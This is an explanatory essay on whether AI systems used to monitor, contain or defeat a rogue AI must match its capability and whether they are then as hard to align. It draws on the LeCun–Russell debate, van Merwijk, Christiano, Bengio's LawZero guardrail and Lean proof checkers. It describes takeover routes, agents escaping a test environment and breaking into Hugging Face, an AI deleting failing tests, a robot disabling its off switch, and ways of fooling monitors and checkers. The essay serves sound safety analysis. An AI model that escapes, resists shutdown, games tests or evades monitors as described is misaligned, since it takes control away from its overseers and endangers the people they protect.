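# Must defender AIs match a rogue AI's capability, and are they then as hard to align?

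## What is the argument that AI defenders presuppose solved alignment?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision, writing and running software, searching the web and operating other programs. Some researchers fear that such a system could pursue aims nobody gave it and resist attempts to stop it. To lower that risk, people who build or regulate AI can train systems to behave well, limit what those systems can reach, or delay building stronger ones. They can also use other AI systems to watch for a dangerous one, block it and, if necessary, defeat it.

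Critics' standing objection to that last proposal is that a protecting system would have to be about as capable as the system it guards against, and that people would also have to be able to trust it. They argue that until somebody knows how to make AI that capable trustworthy, there are no protectors to use, and that by then the hardest part of the problem is already solved. The objection depends on both a claim about how capable defenders must be and a claim about how hard they are to make trustworthy.

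### The proposal

In a March 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described the proposal as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He expected many developers to improve AI gradually. Some would succeed in making their systems safe and controllable, and people could use those systems against any that went wrong. He also expected breakthroughs to spread fast, so bad actors would not have better technology than everyone else. For example, a foreign government's AI that tried to sway American voters would first have to get past each voter's own AI assistant, "at least as smart as it", which would discard the message as a spam filter does.

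LeCun had gone further in a 2019 Facebook exchange, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He argued that a machine built only to neutralise a superintelligent one gone bad would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists. In one version of his argument he assumes the defenders match the rogue AI's intelligence, and in the other its computing power. He doesn't dispute that defenders must keep up, but expects that they will and that their builders will know how to control them.

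Companies now sell versions of the idea. In *The future is AI vs. AI*, published by Axios in September, Bomey and Sabin (2026) reported that industry executives and researchers saw more AI as the surest answer to a run of security failures. Axios had just revealed that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic incidents, when the public had known of only dozens. The executives wanted AI to help write guardrails, investigate and stop rogue agents, secure computer systems and build safer training environments. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced an open-source platform that monitors AI agents and can potentially quarantine them. Bomey and Sabin also give an example of AI investigating AI. When OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to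 assess the attack after the guardrails on American models interfered with the work.

This is a more modest claim than LeCun's. Attackers, both human and artificial, have outpaced defences that rely on people alone, so defenders need automation too. That doesn't show that automation would hold against the most capable AI in existence. Bomey and Sabin also say that humans will still have to set the right priorities and goals for the policing systems, which is close to the objection that AI defenders presuppose solved alignment.

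### The terms

An aligned AI reliably does what the people responsible for it intend, including when nobody is watching and when circumstances are new. If a programmer asks it to make software pass its tests, it fixes the software, whereas a misaligned AI might delete the failing tests. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak described alignment as "doing the right thing, even when you are out of the training distribution", meaning in situations unlike those the system learned from. He wrote that nobody yet knew how to guarantee this at whatever level of reliability a high-stakes use might require.

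A rogue AI pursues aims its operators did not authorise and acts outside their control. One example is an agent that copies itself to an outside server and keeps running there after its operators end the job. A rogue AI need not have a hostile motive. In the 2019 exchange, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a toy model in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button that disables the person. The plan that earns the most reward includes pressing the button.

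Not every rogue AI is a catastrophe. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which uses "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A rogue agent that operators can shut down in a minute may not meet that definition.

A defender AI is one that people use to prevent, detect, contain or defeat harmful action by another AI, such as a monitor that reads each command an agent issues and halts the suspicious ones. The frontier is the highest level of AI capability at a given time, including in models that companies are testing but haven't released.

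The capability gap is how far the best trusted defender lags behind the rogue on the abilities that matter in the conflict. If a rogue AI can find a flaw in a bank's software in an hour and the best trusted defender takes a week, the gap is large, even if the two write equally good essays. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that intelligence is a collection of skills, and that two very different minds cannot be ranked with one number. A defender can therefore be ahead of the rogue on one ability and behind on another.

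### The objection, step by step

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, put the objection to LeCun directly. LeCun argues that good people will use powerful good AIs to stop bad ones, but as Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, answers, that fails if there are no powerful good AIs, which is possible if nobody has solved the technical problem of alignment. In steps, the full argument is:

1. The matching premise: defenders can stop a rogue AI only if they are about as capable as the most dangerous AI.
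2. The difficulty premise: a defender of a given capability is as hard to align as any other AI of that capability.
3. The conclusion: people must solve alignment at the frontier before AI defenders can protect them from a rogue AI at the frontier.

The argument also assumes that an unaligned defender offers no protection. In the 2019 exchange, Tony Zador, LeCun's co-author on the article under debate, suggested building "protector robots" to stop other robots from killing people. Russell called the idea "frankly terrifying". Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, took Russell to mean that such robots would carry weapons and could be misaligned themselves.

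Suppose capability for a particular defensive job can be measured as a single number. Let R be the rogue's capability and N the minimum capability a defender needs to stop it. Let G be the highest capability at which people can align AI in general, and T the highest at which they can align a defender. Defence works when T ≥ N. Under the matching premise, N is roughly equal to R, and under the difficulty premise, T equals G. The condition then becomes G ≥ R, so people must already be able to align AI as capable as the rogue.

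The conclusion doesn't follow if either premise is false. Suppose the rogue AI has a capability of 100 and people can align AI in general up to 70. If a defender at 60 is enough, the matching premise is false and defence works with systems people already know how to align. Or suppose a defender needs to reach 95, but its narrow job makes it easier to align, so people can build a trustworthy one at that level. Then the difficulty premise is false, and defence again works without anyone having solved alignment at 100.

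The plan can still fail even if the matching premise is false. If stopping the rogue takes a defender at 80 and people can align nothing above 70, defenders don't need to match the rogue, but they still lose. The defence fails when the capability gap, R − T, exceeds the largest gap it can tolerate, R − N. The matching premise is the extreme view that the tolerable gap is close to zero.

Answering the difficulty premise can also make the matching premise harder to answer. In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight imagines a guardian AI that monitors the biosphere and releases a countermeasure when another AI makes a plague. Its builders might align it by having a weaker AI supervise it, or by making its workings understandable to people. If those measures leave it slower, less informed or less free to act, it will lose to an AI whose builders skipped them. Researchers call this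 loss of capability an alignment tax. A defender may be easier to align because it is weaker, and it may then lack the capability that the matching premise says it needs.

Alignment researcher John Wentworth's objection to using AI defenders does not depend on the exact size of the capability gap. His essay *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) compares using one AI to oversee another with asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He argues that people use an AI overseer because they cannot see the problems themselves, so they cannot notice when it fails. One commenter replied that a weak overseer could still be useful if its only possible output were a signal to switch the other AI off. If it missed something, people would be no worse off than without it, apart from its cost and the risk that they become careless. Wentworth answered that the real safety in such schemes comes from other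 tools, above all methods for reading what goes on inside an AI, and that a second AI adds little. If he is right, people would still lack those tools even where a weak defender was strong enough to win.

### Three meanings of "match"

People who argue over whether defenders must match a rogue AI often have different things in mind.

Matching a rogue AI's capability can mean having the same kinds of skill. On this view, a defender protecting a computer network must understand how attackers break in, much as a detective must understand burglary, though it might understand this less well than the attacker does. The claim that defence draws on broadly all the abilities of attack, sometimes called the offence-defence symmetry thesis, is about this kind of matching.

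A stricter meaning is that both systems have the same level of skill. LeCun's spam filter meets this standard because the voter's assistant is at least as smart as the AI trying to reach the voter. A defender that knows every branch of computer security as well as a competent junior engineer would have the same kinds of skill as an expert attacker, but at a lower level.

The remaining meaning of matching a rogue AI is that all the defenders together have the same total capacity as it does. Barak uses this meaning when he measures intelligence, to a first approximation, in units of computing power and divides the world's supply among attackers, defenders and neutral commercial uses. Order holds today because the resources behind policing and defence outweigh those of criminals, terrorists and rogue states, and he expects it to hold with AI if defenders' intelligence outweighs attackers' in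 the same way. His example is North Korea, which is poor and isolated despite having an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, an arsenal that might have let a state rule the world two hundred years ago. The damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. Barak concedes that intelligence may amplify attack and defence by different factors, so the safe ratio could shift.

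Total capacity looks like the easiest standard for weak defenders to meet, because enough of them will add up to any total. But a thousand junior engineers can match one great engineer only if the work divides into pieces that each of them can handle. Barak instead writes of aligned superintelligent AIs outweighing unaligned ones, so he too needs alignment to work at that level of capability. He rejects the idea that one misaligned superintelligence is enough to doom everyone else.

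AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* says in its short answer that the defender must be reliably aligned and keep a strong strategic advantage over every unaligned AI, which is more than a match in any of these senses. It notes that how hard this is depends partly on whether the technologies involved favour attack, as when infecting people is easier than curing them.

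### Four defensive jobs

How capable a defender must be may also depend on its job. Gruetzemacher bases his plan for handling runaway AI on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's incident-response cycle for computer security, and adds a heading for resilience. The resulting plan gives defender AIs four jobs.

Before any rogue AI exists, defenders can fix software flaws, design hardware that lets autonomous machines act only with cryptographic permission, and give people physical switches for power plants. They have time to do this, and no opponent is reacting to them. Gruetzemacher hopes the designers of such barriers need not outsmart a superintelligence, provided the barriers rest on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around.

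Detection means picking out harmful actions, which the rogue AI may be hiding, from many harmless ones. Barak thinks detection favours the defender, because someone avoiding it has to succeed on every query, whereas someone seeking dangerous help from a model that normally refuses needs to succeed only once. He allows, though, that safety may require more computing power for monitoring than for the work being monitored.

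Containing a rogue AI means cutting off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity it needs to operate. Gruetzemacher's measures against an adversarial AI escalate with the severity of the incident. They start with closer monitoring, targeted isolation and deploying countermeasure AI, then move on to shutting down networks and denying access to computing power. The last resort is to turn off the power supply and accept catastrophic side effects. Shutting down a data centre takes little intelligence, but choosing the right one in time may take a lot.

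Defeating an AI at large means removing it permanently. A contained AI may have left dormant copies on scattered devices, may talk people out of deleting it, or may restart itself once restrictions ease. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before the AI is removed would recreate the original threat. If defenders could contain a rogue AI but not defeat it, people would have to keep living with the shutdown.

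### Why the answer matters

Many current safety plans rely on AI labour. Joe Carlsmith uses the term "AI for AI safety", in his essay of that name, for "any strategy that makes central use of future AI labor" to get better at handling the alignment problem, without assuming that human researchers must first make radical progress on it. If AI defenders do presuppose solved alignment, developers cannot count on them for protection in the dangerous period before alignment is solved, and the case for working on alignment directly or slowing frontier development is stronger. If weaker defenders are enough, models that developers already understand could provide protection during that period. If defenders are easier to align than other AI, developers have reason to build specialised ones at the frontier early.

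The answer also affects who holds power. If defenders must stay ahead of every rival, dynomight sees two options: order them to stop anyone else from building new AI, by whatever means necessary, or hope that their head start lasts. AISafety.info warns that a coordinated group of defenders with a lasting advantage might gain uncontested power. If weaker defenders spread across many owners were enough, no one would need to be given that much power.

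## Why might a defender need everything the attacker has?

Much of the discussion of AI risk assumes that defenders must match a rogue AI's capability. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a forum post by the AI safety researcher Chris van Merwijk, states this assumption explicitly and gives reasons for it. He was answering people who think the world can simply decline to build dangerous AI. He thinks people will need aligned AI either to stop others from building such systems or to keep those systems from gathering enough resources to be a threat.

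### The symmetry thesis

Van Merwijk's thesis is about existential threats, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He claims that aligned AI can hold off such a threat indefinitely, without doing the same damage itself, only if it has "broadly speaking all the capabilities" of the misaligned AI it defends against. The defender may need those capabilities at a higher or lower level than the attacker, and it may need others that the attacker doesn't.

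The conditions narrow the claim considerably. It covers only indefinite defense, so a weaker defender might still hold out for two years while researchers work on alignment. It also doesn't cover stopping fraud or ordinary break-ins. But defenders can't get around the claim by destroying every advanced computer chip and preventing anyone from making more, if that would permanently cripple humanity.

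Van Merwijk also gives a stricter version, in which the defensive AI, starting with the attacker's resources, could do all the damage the attacker could. If a rogue AI with a million dollars and a rented data centre could create a deadly virus, so could the defender. But he allows that the defender's abilities may be at a lower level, which is hard to reconcile with this version and with his conclusion that "we cannot build weak AI to defend against strong AI". A defender with all the attacker's abilities at half strength would be a weak AI defending against a strong one. The conclusion follows only if the abilities that matter are all-or-nothing, so that a system below the attacker's level lacks them entirely. Designing a working virus may be one of these, since an almost correct design would not work, but other abilities, such as spotting suspicious payments, come in degrees.

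Van Merwijk supports the thesis with two analogies. Terrorists and state security services both use guns, and both look for weak points, terrorists to exploit them and the services to protect them. The services also need to monitor suspects, which terrorists mostly don't. In computing, malicious hackers who change sides can contribute to security, and security professionals could write malicious software if they wanted to. One commenter objected that very few people on either side understand computer systems comprehensively. Van Merwijk replied that they understand them well enough for what they do, and that both sides have basically the same kind of knowledge.

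Reformed hackers are useful to defenders, which shows that attacking skills help with defence but not that defence requires them. A bank that requires two signatures on large transfers stops some thefts that its clerks could never have planned. Both analogies also involve only humans, who differ far less in intelligence than a rogue AI and a weak defender might, so they are poor evidence about large capability gaps.

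Van Merwijk adds that lopsided conflicts can contain evenly matched fights. An occupying army and a guerrilla force have different aims and resources, but when their soldiers fight, each side needs marksmanship, tactics and coordination. An AI equivalent might be a defender trying to remove a rogue from a server while the rogue tries to stay there. How much this matters depends on how often defenders have to fight this way, since operators who can cut the server's power don't need the skills for such a fight.

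The post opens with a warning that its thesis is "Not well argued for", and van Merwijk admits an exception. An attacker has to find only one weakness, whereas a defender has to ensure there are none. The defender could look for weaknesses one by one, which takes an attacker's skill, or rule out a whole category without knowing what is in it, as programmers do when they prove mathematically that software is free of certain errors. Van Merwijk says ruling out a category takes very different abilities from hacking.

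### Foreseeing an attack

Where no such general measure exists, defenders have to work out what an attacker might do. Van Merwijk argues that this requires the same model of the world that the attacker uses. A hacker and a security specialist make different plans, but both need to understand programming, operating systems and networks, and how weaknesses arise in them. Defenders must also search for weaknesses themselves when one failure, such as a pandemic that kills everyone, would do too much damage for them to wait and learn from it.

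Even so, preventing an attack is a different task from carrying it out, as van Merwijk himself points out in the comments. He gives the example of a pandemic that kills everyone it infects, and says someone has to argue that causing it and preventing it take largely the same skills.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make that argument for computer security in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They consider a technically skilled criminal who wants money and is limited mainly by human labour. Because expert labour is scarce, such criminals have had to choose between tailored attacks on a few valuable targets and crude automated attacks on thousands. AI agents could let them tailor attacks to thousands of targets. Suppose each attempt costs $1, one in a thousand succeeds, and a success brings in $5,000. A criminal who tries 100,000 targets then spends $100,000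 and takes in $500,000.

Zhuo and colleagues do not expect the safeguards built into AI models to prevent this. Developers can filter training data, train models to refuse and block harmful outputs, but criminals can run their own models and remove these protections. Defenders therefore have to protect the targets, and to do that efficiently they need to know which of many flaws attackers are likely to use. According to the paper, existing defensive tools look for flaws but struggle to predict how attacks will happen. This is why companies have long paid people to break into their systems. Zhuo and colleagues want AI agents to do the same work, because human testers cannot keep up with automated attackers.

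Zhuo and colleagues would keep the agents that can attack away from the systems they help to protect. Those agents would work only in isolated, audited replicas of real networks. Developers would use the findings to make repairs and tests, and to train separate agents that only detect, diagnose and fix problems. The defending side as a whole would then have an attacker's skills, but the AI it releases would not. This makes matching an attacker's capability less dangerous, although somebody must still contain the attacking agents. They doubt that alignment alone would keep such abilities out of the wrong hands, and also suggest strict access controls.

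The paper is better evidence about numerous attackers than about highly skilled ones. Zhuo and colleagues write that AI agents "do not need to be expert hackers to be effective attackers", and they leave the special abilities of nation-states out of their model. The danger they describe comes mostly from attacks that are easy to repeat. Their method is also limited because a practice agent reveals only the attacks it can devise. If a rogue AI is far better at devising attacks than the best agent in the test network, the defenders will prepare for the wrong attacks, or for only some of the right ones.

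### One opening is enough

After the 1984 bombing of a Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying, the IRA said it had "only to be lucky once", while its targets would "have to be lucky always". Security specialists make a similar point about computers. In *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, Bruce Schneier explains that attack is easier than defence on the internet mainly because modern systems are complex, and because an attacker picks the time and method while a defender must guard against every type of attack.

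A defender that must close every opening has to be extremely reliable on each one. Suppose a system has 100 possible openings, and a defender has a 99% chance of closing each one, independently of the rest. The chance of closing them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of closing them all, it would need to be about 99.99% reliable on each. *The dual use gap*, a 2026 forum post, raises the same difficulty for the idea that good AI will defend against bad AI. It argues that nobody can guarantee that the defensive AI will find every path before the attacking AI does, or that it will defend everyone.

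This shows that defence can take more work than attack, but more work doesn't necessarily require more skill. If a competent engineer can check each opening, the defender in the example needs many competent engineers or a lot of time. It needs the attacker's level of skill only if some openings are too obscure for a competent engineer to find. Schneier himself thinks attackers have a smaller advantage in conflicts between states. He writes that government cyberattacks do not come without warning, and that attack and defence are more evenly balanced than people suppose.

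A stronger version of the argument, which some writers on AI takeover call the single domain theorem, holds that the entire defence fails if attackers can beat defenders in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover. The domains are whole fields of activity, such as hacking, manipulating people, long-term planning and inventing new technology. The theorem is an argument against the "Swiss cheese" approach to safety, in which several imperfect layers of protection cover each other's holes. In one illustration, an AI escapes from its training environment and persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. It fires the weapon, then threatens to do so again unless people obey.

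Taken literally, the theorem is true by definition, because whoever wins in a domain that is sufficient for takeover can take over. It does not show whether such domains exist. In the illustration, the AI has to escape, persuade a person, gain control of a weapon and survive long enough for its threat to work. Being unbeatable at persuasion would get it through only one of those steps. People could still keep the weapon disconnected from any computer the AI might reach, which requires no skill at persuasion.

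Takeover can be thought of as a set of routes, each made up of steps that must all succeed. A rogue AI wins if it completes any one route, so defenders must block at least one step on every route, but they don't have to beat the rogue in every domain. Suppose there are four routes, through hacking, persuasion, biology and robotics, and all four require the rogue to obtain a large amount of outside computing power. Defenders who control access to computing power can block all four routes even if they are worse than the rogue in all four domains.

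The theorem does establish that defenders can't make up for an open route by guarding the others especially well. If there is a fifth route that needs little computing power, controlling data centres won't close it. Defenders must also realise that it exists, which may be the hardest part when the rogue understands the world better than they do.

### Attacks the defender cannot imagine

A prison guard who has never heard of radio can read every letter and search every visitor, and a prisoner with a hidden transmitter will still get messages out. More guards or more careful searches won't help if none of the guards knows to look for a transmitter. A rogue AI that understands science or human behaviour better than its defenders could likewise use some effect they don't know about.

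This is the strongest reason to think that defenders need the attacker's level of skill, and it applies most clearly to defenders that work from a list of known threats. A guard who kept the prisoner in a sealed steel room, perhaps to stop him digging a tunnel, might block the radio signal without knowing it. But he might open the door for a reason that seemed harmless, and he could not be sure he had blocked everything. A defender that doesn't know what it is missing has the same trouble judging how safe it is.

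Yoshua Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* (2025) that a guardrail AI must be "at least as smart" as any agent it monitors. He was explaining why LawZero, the non-profit he launched in June 2025 to build such an AI, would eventually need far more than its initial $30 million. LawZero planned to demonstrate its method on open-source models, then try to convince donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the most advanced systems.

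The guardrail's job helps to explain why he sets that standard. According to the Irish Examiner's *Computer scientist to develop 'honest' AI that will spot rogue systems*, the guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action leads to harm, and block the action if that probability was above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and an agent proposes a change to a water company's software that has a 30% chance of causing harm through an interaction the guardrail doesn't know about. The guardrail might estimate the chance at 0.1% and allow the change.

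A weaker guardrail could compensate by being cautious. If it recognised that it didn't understand the change, it might put the chance of harm at 5% and block the change. Bengio does want his system to report how unsure it is. But a cautious guardrail would also block many harmless actions it couldn't follow, and the wider the capability gap, the more of the agent's useful work it would stop. The operators of a water supply might accept that, but a company that bought the agent to save time probably would not. Caution also fails if the agent can make a harmful action look like a familiar, safe one, because the guardrail then has no reason to be unsure. Bengio's requirement is therefore most convincing for a guardrail that has to let most useful work through and face an agent that is trying to fool it.

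In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the AI he wants to build to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. He accepts that this kind of defender must match a rogue AI's capability, but not that it would be as hard to align, because he thinks a system can understand a dangerous agent without having goals of its own. He therefore does not conclude that building AI defenders requires solving alignment first.

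### When matching would be enough

Even if a defender must match the attacker's capability, it might not need to exceed it. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), gives a reason to think so, at least for people who start with most of the world's resources.

The name comes from a proof about board games. Suppose the second player had a method that always won in a game like noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. The first player could make any opening move, then "steal" the method by playing as if they were the second player. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

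Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the future, people with aligned AI could use a comparable one to gain a comparable amount of influence. They would aim for influence that serves many purposes, such as money or computing power, because people don't yet know exactly what they want in the long run. Suppose people control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group could follow the AI's strategy. On average, people would still have 99% at the end, and they might do better by working together to shut the AI down.

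To defend themselves by copying an unaligned AI's strategy, people need aligned AI that is about as good at planning, and they need most of the resources. Influence also has to grow roughly in proportion to the resources behind it, and the strategy has to be one they can copy. Christiano discusses several ways this could fail. For example, an unaligned AI could threaten to kill humans, who may be unable to make an equivalent threat because the AI is less fragile. Defenders who obey the law can't copy theft or fraud, and a surprise attack that kills nearly everyone would leave nobody able to copy it.

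Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, raised a further problem in the comments on Christiano's post. He argued that an AI that respects its user's immediate wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, including a failure to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that he meant broad wishes, such as gaining influence that the user can later use as they like, and that the AI would pursue them using everything unaligned AIs know about which resources are useful. His reply shows that the assumption requires a lot of alignment, since people would need trustworthy AI that understands the world as well as the rogue AI does.

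In a discussion with a commenter under his post, van Merwijk compared the symmetry thesis with Christiano's strategy-stealing claim. He said that the symmetry thesis gives a lower bound on the capability defensive AI needs, and strategy-stealing gives an upper bound. Both bounds equal the rogue's capability, so if both claims were right, the minimum capability a defender needs would be exactly the rogue's, which is the matching premise in its strictest form. Van Merwijk thought that probably neither claim was entirely right.

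His summary in the comments makes the symmetry thesis stronger than it was in the post. The post required a defender to have the attacker's kinds of capability, possibly at a lower level, whereas the summary requires it to be "at least as capable as any misaligned AI". Only the stronger version puts N at R or above.

Christiano's strategy-stealing argument doesn't show that a defender needs all of the attacker's capabilities. It assumes that both sides have the same capabilities, then derives how well the side with more resources can do. A government could in principle copy terrorists by secretly shooting them, but it usually has better options. The upper bound on the capabilities a defender needs also depends on how resources are divided. If the rogue held most of the world's resources, a defender that merely equalled its skill could still lose.

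### Which kind of match each argument supports

Some of these arguments suggest that a defender needs the same kinds of skill as the attacker, and others that it needs the same level of skill or total capacity. Most require further assumptions to show that the defender must be equally skilled.

| Argument | Kind of match it supports | What it would take to reach equal skill |
|---|---|---|
| Van Merwijk's symmetry thesis | Same kinds of skill | The important abilities are all-or-nothing |
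| Zhuo and colleagues on learning to attack | Same kinds of skill, and enough total capacity to keep up with many attacks | Attackers succeed through rare talent more than through volume |
| An attacker needs only one opening | Total capacity | Only an expert can find some of the openings |
| The single domain theorem | None directly; defenders must block every route | Some routes can be blocked only by outdoing the rogue at its best skill |
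| Attacks the defender cannot imagine | Same level of skill | Nothing more, unless a general countermeasure stops the attack anyway |
| Bengio's guardrail | Same level of skill | Nothing more, if the guardrail can't afford to block whatever it doesn't understand |
| Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption | None; it takes equal skill as given | A separate argument that no cheaper defence would work |

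The objection to AI defenders works only if a defender must be as skilled as the attacker, because it assumes that the difficulty of aligning a system depends on how capable the system is. People might be able to align a defender with weaker versions of all the attacker's skills long before they could align the attacker. Running many copies of that defender would not make any single copy more capable or, on the same assumption, harder to align. The objection is therefore strongest when a defender has to judge actions it may not understand, cannot simply refuse them, and faces an AI that knows something it doesn't.

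## Where does defence take less capability than attack?

If people finish building defences before a rogue AI appears, those defences could take much less capability than judging the AI's actions as they happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler debated this in the comments on Drexler's proposal for keeping AI systems from colluding. Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, and Drexler is an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology.

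### Preparing before the stronger AI exists

Yudkowsky granted that people might get some fairly weak AI systems not to cooperate with each other, but asked how they would use those systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world "six months later". Drexler agreed that this was the key question. He replied that the systems Yudkowsky called weak could still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and mock attacks, so long as each task had limits on time and resources. People could use them to build defences before any stronger AI existed. The defenders could gather as many physical resources as they needed and restrict what later adversaries could get, so whatever stronger systems planned would have little effect.

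Yudkowsky assumes that stronger systems will follow within months and that ordinary defences won't stop them. He thought the best use of a weak AI was a single drastic engineering project, using nanotechnology to keep stronger AIs from destroying the world, and he didn't think even that plan had a good chance of working. Drexler assumes that people will have time to build the defences and be willing to pay for them, and that a very intelligent system can't do much harm without materials or machinery.

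Another commenter objected that even a superintelligence couldn't design working nanotechnology from published papers, because it would need many experiments and a lot of robotic labour. If so, a rogue AI would take longer to become dangerous. But Drexler also expected "extraordinarily capable technologies" to arrive quickly, and the same delays would apply to his defences.

Suppose a country has 5,000 water plants, and trusted AI systems working with human crews can secure 500 a month. If a rogue AI appears after six months, 2,000 plants are still open to attack, but after ten months all of them are secured. The answer therefore depends partly on how long the work takes compared with how much warning people get. It also depends on whether the finished defences can hold against an AI far more capable than the systems that built them.

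In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that a late switch to defence is possible. Analysts can draw up plans before events force leaders to endorse them, and AI can then help to deploy "verifiably defensive systems" on a huge scale. Having a plan ready saves time, but the water plants remain vulnerable until someone secures them. Drexler also relies less on weak systems than before, and now expects safety tools to be as capable as the systems they secure. He expects trust to come from how people divide up and check the work. This addresses the premise that defenders as capable as a rogue AI would be as hard to align, but not the premise that defenders must be that capable.

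### Checking a proof without understanding it

Finding two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer, 83 and 97, with one multiplication and without knowing how it was found. Being more intelligent doesn't help someone get a wrong answer past that check.

Formal proofs extend this to much harder problems. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a computer can check each one against fixed rules of logic. Many mathematicians write these proofs in a programming language called Lean. Freer and Subramanian's lecture notes *Lean* (2026) describe its design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". The kernel is the program that does the checking. People have to trust only the kernel, so it doesn't matter whether the proof was written by a person or an AI, or whether its author was brilliant, careless or malicious.

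On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. Lean's users certified it as correct the next day.

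The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks on Alpöge's proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several independent checkers then verified a data-only export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes on 80.

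None of these checkers requires any insight into prime numbers. People had good grounds to accept the proof before they understood it. The 22 November draft of Rubinstein's (2026) guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran to 265 pages and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. For this one job, then, a checker far less capable than the prover was good enough.

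### Attacks on the checker

An AI that can't prove a claim might look for a bug in the checker instead. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem. Both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's chief architect, de Moura, traces the false acceptances to two unrelated programming mistakes, one in each checker. Lean's developers had a fix for the official kernel an hour after receiving the bug report.

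A second checker makes an attacker's job harder, but an attacker good enough to find a bug in each checker can still get a false proof past both. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) was sceptical that a second checker is worth having. Its author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura's account described several. A researcher at OpenAI, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity, had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

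Lean's developers responded with con-leche, a checker that has been proved consistent. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) reports that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. If standard set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can't accept a proof of a false statement. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause an error, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The same bug is very unlikely to affect both languages. De Moura announced this on 15 October, five weeks before the Riemann proof arrived.

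People can trust con-leche without trusting Claude, the frontier AI that built this defence, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that Claude wrote. Claude's role therefore supports the matching premise less than it might seem to. The objection to AI defenders concerns the systems people must trust, and here that system is a small program with no aims. People can use a powerful AI they don't trust to build a defence, provided they can check the result.

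So far, the checkers have faced people and AI systems looking for bugs, but no determined rogue AI. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless explicitly asked to.

### A proof covers only its statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but somebody still has to make sure the statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of that version could pass the checker. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If a company asks an AI to prove that no outsider can read its customer files, and the formal statement leaves out the backup copies, a valid proof will still leave the backups exposed.

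Weak statements occur in practice. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of them came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code in about 38 of those didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could have been misled.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because it takes only a few lines and experts had examined it beforehand. The classification of finite simple groups, another theorem that AI has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. Lean's reference manual lists "unaligned AI" among the situations that call for its strictest procedure, in which people write the statement themselves in a trusted environment before they look at the proof.

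An AI's written explanation needs separate checking too. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a Lean proof may not follow the written argument that an AI translated it from. One of their examples is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Lean proof can still be correct despite the mismatch, but passing the check doesn't show that the written argument is correct, because the checker tests only the Lean version.

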